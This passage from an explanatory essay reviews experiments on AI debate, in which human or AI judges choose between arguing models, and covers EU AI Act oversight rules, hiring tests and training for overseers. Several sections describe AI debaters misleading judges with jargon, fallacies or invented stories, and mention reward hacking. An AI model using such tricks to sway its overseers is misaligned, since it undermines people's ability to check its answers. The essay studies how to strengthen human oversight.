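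Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a more persuasive AI in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the software picked the one that a model rated most persuasive. Judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after hearing a single advisor and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

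If the strict version of the domain-expertise view were right, these judges would have scored about 60 percent, the same as without a debate. They scored 28 points higher. A vote or a track record would not have helped them, because the two debaters were copies of the same model and defended randomly assigned answers. The judges must have learned something from the debates, though it could have been knowledge of the story rather than skill in judging advisors.

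### What the quotations contribute

A judge who reads a decisive quotation knows the part of the story that matters. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81 percent of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers also tested an AI judge, which became less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, and more accurate when they could quote but not argue. The arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, at least with that judge. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true.

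Verified quotations make answers to these questions easier to check than to find, as with the factors of 8,051. It can still be hard for the judge to decide whether a quotation settles the question. The dermatologists who used CORA often thought that a guideline passage supported a wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent can point out that the passage doesn't support the answer, or quote the sentence that follows it.

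This only works if the opponent finds the right passage. Khan and colleagues found that poor use of evidence by the debater with the right answer contributed to 67 percent of wrong verdicts, and Michael and colleagues put the figure at 46 percent. Better debaters might therefore improve verdicts more than better judges would. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single advisor was more persuasive.

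Two earlier experiments, published by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, used the same collection of stories and found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns. The judges could look at the story for 90 seconds, and Michael and colleagues suggest that they may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters. Michael and colleagues also think the debaters had less reason to be truthful, because they did not have to defend their arguments for long.

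### Judges who already have an opinion

People are more likely to have opinions about vaccines than about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o, either in a debate or as a single advisor. GPT-4o could cite reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With a single advisor, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

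Compared with a single advisor, debate helped mainstream judges mostly by keeping them from being talked out of right answers. The published figures imply that they gave up wrong answers about as often after a debate (43 percent of the time) as after a single advisor (42 percent), but gave up right answers much less often (13 percent, compared with 36 percent). Sceptical judges were right 69 percent of the time after debates and 64 percent after a single advisor, a difference that could be due to chance.

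In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used no hidden text. Their questions came from ten little-known areas of science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers expected to know more than the judges. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, and each judge saw only one session.

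Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after hearing a debate, and changed from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after hearing a single advisor. The table compares the experiments, with judges' accuracy in percent. Where the third column has two figures, the first is for the debate sessions.

| Experiment | Advisors | Without advice or before it | After a debate | After a single advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
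| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50 | 84 | 74 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50 | 78 | 80 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60 | 88 | 78 |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63 and 61 | 70 | 60 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41 and 51 | 58 | 49 |

The 16-point gain in the last row may have brought people with false beliefs little further than the 50 percent accuracy they would get by guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which gives the final accuracy of 57.6 percent a margin of error of about ten points either way. The nine-point gap between debate and a single advisor could also be due to chance.

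Final accuracy was much lower in these two studies than in the debates about stories, as the domain-expertise view would predict if quotations had been making up for the judges' lack of knowledge. But quotations may not explain the difference, because the later studies also differed in their judges, their debaters and the beliefs that people started with, and Rahman and colleagues did give the debaters sources to cite. A better test would give human judges the same debates with and without the quotations.

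### How much more the debaters should know

Experiments with AI judges suggest that debate works best when the debaters know more than the judge, but not so much more that the judge cannot follow them. Carro and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, debate was little better than having the AI judge answer directly if the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge. Such debates could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

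Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put their own questions to AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent. It may have been too close to the debaters in ability, though the drop could also be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, in tests on code and logic, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers' summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommends checking that they are before using debate on a new kind of question. It also recommends checking whether the judge verifies the answer in response to a debater's criticism or just takes the debater's word for it.

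In the study by Carro and colleagues, a fixed rule of asking another model would have been quicker and more accurate than a debate. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the AI judges, was right on 93 percent of the questions before it read any debate, probably because the facts were in its training data. People who had read a debate were right on 58 percent. Debates before non-experts are more useful for questions that no trusted model can already answer.

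### Differences between judges

The two best judges in the study by Michael and colleagues judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time, and each judge in the better half was right at least 90 percent of the time. If every judge had an 84 percent chance of being right, a given pair would have about a 0.2 percent chance of getting all 36 right. The streak is less surprising because this pair was picked out afterwards as the best, but it still hints at real differences between judges.

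These differences between judges seem to matter less in debates than with a single advisor. Michael and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much judges vary in each format. They estimate that in debates between people, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 90 percent of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below average about 79 percent. With GPT-4 as a single advisor, the figures are about 97 and 52 percent, although they come from only 76 sessions. Khan and colleagues also found that judges differed less in debates.

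A separate skill may therefore show most clearly when a judge questions one advisor and has to find the weak points without an opponent's help. The New York judges advised each other to ask the AI to summarise the whole story, since its training sometimes led it to reveal the right answer, or to ask for the sentences around a quotation. This advice relies on knowledge of the advisor rather than the story, as the separate-skill view would predict. It is also easy to write down, so a judge with no special talent could follow it.

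Judges made some mistakes by stopping too early. In a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to respond. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations, which would be an example of what Kasparov called a better process.

There is little evidence on whether judges improve with practice. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after each debate and held regular sessions to discuss mistakes, but the participants and conditions changed during the seven months of the experiment. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training. Accuracy stayed between 86 and 92 percent in their experiments with GPT-4 models, run from November to January. They used new questions each time and often changed the debaters' instructions, which could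 have hidden some improvement.

The way Khan and colleagues selected judges may explain part of the judges' high accuracy. They trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their decisions well, without selecting for correct answers. Rahman and colleagues selected judges mainly for their beliefs, and Carro and colleagues recruited people online who each judged one session, so the results of these two studies may be closer to what an untrained person would achieve.

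### Calibration and voting

The judges Khan and colleagues selected were somewhat underconfident in debates. They gave 65 percent of their verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those were right. About 77 percent of the others must have been right. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

Trusting other groups in this way would be riskier. The New York judges were underconfident when their confidence was moderate but overconfident when it was above 90 percent. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right only 75 percent of the time.

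Rahman and colleagues scored their judges' confidence by average squared error. A judge who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. The judges did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and worse after hearing a single advisor, scoring 0.335.

Combining several people's verdicts by a fixed rule improved accuracy more than any other change to the judging. When Khan and colleagues weighted up to six judges' votes by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. In Carro and colleagues' study, small groups using a similar rule reached 65 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate did not make them more accurate. The best results in both studies therefore came from using two of the three views' methods together, with people judging the arguments and a rule combining their verdicts.

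### When the better speaker is wrong

Debate can also mislead judges who focus on style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to decide which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story they had not read. In most of the debates, one AI used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. That AI accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

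The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. A side would therefore win about 17 points more often when it used a trick than when its opponent did. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. The study also had too few judges to show which tricks worked.

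The debaters in this experiment argued from the same facts and were told not to invent any. But even when the evidence is real, the judge has to be able to tell a good inference from a bad one. That ability is partly general reasoning, which would suggest that judging is a separate skill. On a technical question, though, the judge may need to know the subject to recognise that an impressive term adds nothing to the argument.

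Future AI advisors may be harder to resist. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders gained less than human persuaders from arguing for a true claim rather than a false one. The researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. Debate is meant to protect people by giving them an opposing debater, but these experiments did not include one.

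### When both advisors may be wrong

In all of these debates, one side had the right answer, so a judge who finds a fatal flaw in one side's case can safely choose the other side. With real advisors, that is safe only if the question has just two possible answers.

When both advisors make the same error on a yes/no question, they agree, so there is nothing to debate. An organisation could still assign one AI to argue against the agreed answer. In the earlier example with more shared error, two advisors agree in 84 of every 100 cases and are right in 72 of those. A judge who is right in 88 percent of debates would get about 74 of the 84 right, two more than by accepting the agreed answer. A judge who is right in 70 percent of debates would get only 59 right. Debating every agreed answer would improve accuracy only if the judge were right more than 86 percent of the time, or overruled the advisors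 only after a very one-sided debate.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test. They asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time, and told them that it was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75 percent, and Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare oversight methods with that policy.

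Another format lets the judge reject an answer without accepting a rival one. Under the instructions for AI judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one debater wins if its answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and the other wins if that answer is wrong. The second debater does not have to know the right answer. A human judge who finds neither of two advisors trustworthy could use the same format, with a separate debate about each advisor's answer.

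The judge would still need to tell whether an objection is sound. In mathematics this may only require checking one line of a proof, but other subjects are not always so simple to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that methods like debate assume one person can judge each small part of a problem correctly, while in difficult research even experts may disagree about how much a single experiment proves.

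## Selecting and training people to oversee several AIs

An organisation that wants a person to judge between AI advisors must decide whom to appoint and what to teach them. European Union law will soon require organisations to appoint suitable overseers for some AI systems.

### What European law requires

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. *Article 14* requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override them and stop them.

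Neither article defines competence. Article 14's list covers knowledge of the system but not of the subject, such as medicine or lending. In the Act's preamble, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers* also emphasizes knowledge of AI, describing competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". But the word "necessary" arguably covers subject knowledge too, if nobody could oversee the system without it.

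*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Employers must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The regulation kept the separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent.

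Guidelines and standards may add more detail. The Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the duties of developers and users among those it plans. European standards bodies are also drafting a standard on human oversight, and DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has sections on testing for over-reliance and on training material, but its only heading about reviewers' competency concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For that use, Article 14 usually requires two competent people to confirm each match separately. According to DIN, public consultation on the draft ended on 7 October 2026. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains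 that nobody has yet explained who the overseer should be or how to enforce the duty.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool with no legal force, recommends that overseers be both qualified in the relevant subject and trained on the system's limits and known failures. It also recommends that institutions list the abilities each role needs. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that only someone with expertise in radiology or finance may be able to challenge a system that reads brain scans or scores mortgage applicants.

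These documents mainly cover a person overseeing one system. The checklist recommends a tie-breaking procedure for when two overseers disagree or an overseer disagrees with a highly confident system, but it doesn't cover two systems that contradict each other. An organisation with several AI advisors therefore has to work out for itself what competence means.

### A hiring test made from past disagreements

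Althöfer proposed a match between two chess players with identical machines. An employer can adapt this by having every candidate judge the same recorded disagreements. For example, an accounting firm could build a test as follows.

1. Collect past questions to which the firm now knows the right answer, and record what each of its two AI advisors answered and why.
2. Keep the questions on which the advisors disagreed and one of them was right.
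3. Use an older batch of these disputes to work out which advisor is better on which topic. Following the better one on each topic is the combination rule that candidates have to beat.
4. Give every candidate the same newer disputes, along with the advisors' records from the older batch, and count how often each candidate picks the right answer.

Candidates should be able to look things up and run checks, as they would at work, but not to question the advisors further.

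Suppose the test has 200 disputes, 140 about domestic tax and 60 about overseas tax. The table shows how many disputes each policy and each of two candidates settles correctly.

| Who decides | Domestic (140) | Overseas (60) | Total (200) | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow advisor A | 110 | 20 | 130 | 65% |
| Always follow advisor B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 35% |
| Follow A on domestic tax and B on overseas tax | 110 | 40 | 150 | 75% |
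| First candidate | 108 | 36 | 144 | 72% |
| Second candidate | 116 | 44 | 160 | 80% |

The first candidate beats the best single advisor by 7 points but loses to the rule, so the firm would do better with the rule. The second candidate beats both. The rule settles 50 disputes wrongly and the second candidate settles 40 wrongly, which is a fifth of the possible improvement. If the advisors split in this way on 20 percent of the firm's questions, hiring the second candidate would raise the firm's final accuracy by one percentage point compared with the rule. Whether that gain justifies a salary depends on how much a wrong answer costs the firm.

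The test should also include some answers on which the advisors agree, because an arbiter may be the only person who could notice a shared error. Agreed answers should be wrong about as often in the test as they are on the job. Suppose 14 out of 100 agreed answers to yes/no questions are wrong, and a candidate rejects 7 of them but also rejects 10 of the 86 right ones. That leaves 3 fewer correct answers than accepting them all. If half the agreed answers had been wrong, a candidate who rejected the same proportions would have added about 19 correct answers and looked very skilled.

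### How long the test has to be

A short test can't reliably distinguish a good arbiter from a mediocre one. If someone's true selection accuracy is p, their score on n disputes will vary by chance with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For someone with a true accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error of the test score is 6.5 percentage points with 50 disputes and 3.2 points with 200. Suppose an employer sets the pass mark at about 75 percent, to accept people whose true accuracy is 80 percent and reject those at 70 percent. With 50 disputes, about a fifth of the weaker candidates would pass and about a fifth of the stronger ones would fail. With 200 disputes, each error rate would fall to about 5 percent.

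Ranking two candidates takes fewer disputes. If one has a true accuracy of 80 percent and the other 70, the better one will score higher about 95 percent of the time on a test of 100 disputes. But the employer can't be sure that the difference in scores isn't due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the employer needs about 290 disputes, or somewhat fewer if the candidates tend to find the same ones hard.

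Luck matters more when there are many candidates. If 20 people all have a true accuracy of 70 percent and take a test of 50 disputes, the highest score will be about 82 percent on average. The employer would probably hire the top scorer and be disappointed. The employer can avoid this by giving the best few candidates a second test with new disputes and using only the second score. This also takes less time than giving every candidate a long test, since 200 disputes at three minutes each take ten hours.

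Finding enough disputes may be harder than finding the time. If one advisor is right and the other wrong on 20 percent of questions, collecting 200 disputes takes about 1,000 past questions with known answers, and setting the combination rule takes additional questions. A small firm could instead hire someone for a trial period, record their decisions, and check them as the right answers become known.

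### Why not hire by credentials?

Years of service only weakly predict who will use AI advice well. Experience helped with mammograms but made little difference with chest X-rays or forecasting models.

Ability in the subject is a better guide, though probably not as good as a long work-sample test. Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that, of two candidates, the one who does better without AI would also do better with it 61 to 72 percent of the time. If candidates' true accuracy in choosing between AIs has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a test of 50 disputes would identify the better of two candidates about 71 percent of the time, and a test of 200 about 82 percent. The test figures assume that the test disputes resemble future ones. The comparison also somewhat favours the test, because Riedl and Weidmann studied conversations with one AI, not choices between two.

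Credentials are still useful when an employer has no answer key for a test, as with strategic plans, or when the law requires a licence. Qualified people are also more likely to recognise errors that the AIs share. A test that includes shared errors only as often as they occur in practice will have too few to measure this ability well. It makes sense to require a qualification where shared errors would be dangerous, then use the test to choose among the qualified candidates.

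No test of ability can show whether someone will use that ability under pressure. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Staff who ran Robodebt, an Australian system that wrongly demanded repayments from people on welfare, could in theory override it, but managers told them to put speed ahead of accuracy. Overseers therefore need the authority and time to disagree as much as they need competence. The checklist recommends limiting how many cases an overseer handles per shift and protecting people from reprisals if they stop the system.

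How often an overseer agrees with the AI is not a good measure of performance either. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 percent of the time. That could mean that they checked each recommendation and it was usually right, or that they hardly checked at all. We would need to know the outcomes of the cases to tell which.

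### Training with feedback

The most obvious way to train people is to tell them afterwards which answer was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect of this feedback in 74 earlier studies of people working with AI, but only ten had given it to participants. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

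The table shows the estimated synergy in standard deviations, with the range that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value. A positive figure means that people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

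Across all studies, the evidence that feedback makes a difference is weak. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely if it did as if it did not. In studies where the AI gave explanations, they were 21 times as likely, but where it gave none, feedback was not associated with better results. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the explanations are. This would fit the dermatologists' experience with CORA, whose citations often persuaded them of wrong answers when they had no feedback.

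None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some people to receive feedback and others not, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. Only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. The analysis also can't show how long any benefit lasts, since the typical study ended after one session. But most studies reported only average performance, which includes the early cases that people judged before they had learned anything, so the true benefit of feedback could be larger than measured. In three studies with results for each case, participants learned to side with the better-performing AI over time, but only when they had information that could show them when it was better.

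Experiments with two advisors give more direct support. In Jaquiery and Yeung's history tasks, feedback made people much more likely to choose the accurate advisor. But people can read too much into a few results, as the students who chose between economists did.

If advisor A is right in 65 percent of its disputes with advisor B, B will still be ahead about 24 percent of the time after 5 disputes and about 9 percent of the time after 10. An arbiter who sees five disputes a year on a topic would need several years to learn reliably which advisor to trust on it. Colleagues who share one record of disputes can learn much faster.

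Feedback also has to be prompt and accurate, and many jobs don't provide that. A radiologist may not find out for years that a patient had cancer. Employers can instead train people on old cases with known outcomes, including disputes not used in the hiring test. Althöfer had a similar idea in 1985. He thought people who understood little about chess could develop a feeling for good positions by choosing between two computers' moves and watching what followed.

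### Other kinds of training

Trainees can also practise on cases where an advisor is known to have been wrong. The EDPS recommends this and cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced over-reliance. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses to people helped them perform better with it on a control task. General lessons about AI may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors.

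Practising with wrong advice could also make people reject too much good advice, as the professors who examined ear images did. Trainers should therefore tell people how often the advisor is wrong in real work, and include enough correct advice for them to practise accepting it.

The EDPS recommends continuing this practice on the job by regularly planting errors and recording how accurately and quickly overseers respond, provided that this harms nobody. A few planted errors give a very imprecise estimate of an overseer's detection rate. Even with 50, someone who catches 35 has an estimated rate of 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

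Calibration exercises ask people to state how confident they are in each decision and later show them how often they were right. If a trainee is 80 percent sure of each of 50 decisions but gets only 31 right (62 percent), the gap is unlikely to be bad luck. For an arbiter, the most useful part of this record is how often they were right when they overruled the usual advisor. Caplin and colleagues found that well-calibrated people gained more from AI, but they compared people who already differed in calibration, so training someone to be better calibrated might not produce the same gain.

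Another method is to have people record their own answer before they see advice. The EDPS recommends considering this for tasks that aren't urgent, because it helps detect over-reliance and can reduce it. The employer can see who changes right answers to wrong ones and who refuses good advice. But people tend to cling to an opinion they have already formed, as they do with forecasts, so the method probably suits experts better than novices.

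This training can go out of date when a developer updates an advisor, so the EDPS recommends reviewing the oversight procedure after each update. Lessons about the old model's weak points may no longer be true, but habits such as checking citations or recording one's confidence should still be useful.

### Dividing the work

An organisation could split the work between a subject expert and a record keeper, who logs each advisor's results by topic and decides which disputes the expert should see. It may then not need one person who knows both the subject and the advisors. Article 26 arguably permits this, because it leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff when they carry out the oversight measures a developer specifies.

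Suppose the firm in the accounting example has an expert who would settle 80 percent of disputes correctly on either topic. If the expert judged all 200 disputes, 160 decisions would be right. If the record keeper instead followed advisor A on the 140 domestic disputes and sent only the 60 overseas ones to the expert, 110 domestic and 48 overseas decisions would be right, for a total of 158. The firm would get two fewer decisions right and save 70 percent of the expert's time on disputes.

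The expert could spend some of that time checking agreed answers, where the record keeper's log is least useful because no dispute draws attention to an error. If 5 percent of agreed answers are wrong, a random sample of 140 would contain about seven wrong ones. Correcting seven answers may not justify the work, but finding that five of them stem from the same misunderstanding of a tax relief would. The EDPS warns that such sampling often happens after decisions have taken effect, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

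For important decisions, the expert could judge every dispute without knowing which advisor has the better record in the log. On the domestic disputes, the expert is right 80 percent of the time and A 79 percent. If their errors are independent, the expert and A agree on 67 percent of disputes and are right on 94 percent of those. A third person can settle the rest. This follows the checklist's advice that two people should assess serious decisions independently and have an agreed way of breaking ties. If the expert saw the log first, they would probably agree with A more often, but that agreement would be weaker evidence.

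The two roles can't be entirely separate. The expert has to help define the topics, because the record keeper might not know that overseas sales fall under different rules. The expert also has to tell the record keeper which answers turned out to be right.

### Losing subject skill through disuse

An overseer who spends years choosing between finished answers gets less practice at producing them. This would matter most when both advisors are wrong or unavailable, since the overseer would then have to rely on their own knowledge.

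Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its automated systems failed and the pilots could not fly the plane safely by hand. The EDPS attributes this partly to the pilots' poor understanding of the automation and their reliance on it. One accident can't show how quickly skill fades, and the pilots may never have had enough training for this situation, rather than having lost the skill through disuse.

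Overseers may also let another AI judge for them. McClune cites a September 2026 report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Overseers who do this get less practice and may adopt an error that the advisors share.

An organisation could easily miss a decline in an arbiter's skill. If the advisors disagree and one of them is right on 20 percent of questions, and the arbiter's accuracy in choosing between them falls from 80 to 70 percent, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points. Better advisors could more than make up for that, so overall accuracy could rise while the arbiter got worse.

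Testing overseers without the AI, as the EDPS checklist recommends, would show the decline directly. With twenty unaided questions a month, or 240 a year, a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent between one year and the next would be about two and a half times the standard error, so it would probably not be chance. The questions would also give overseers some of the practice they had lost. New staff may need more of this practice than experienced staff, because someone who has always worked with AI advisors may never have learned to answer the questions alone.
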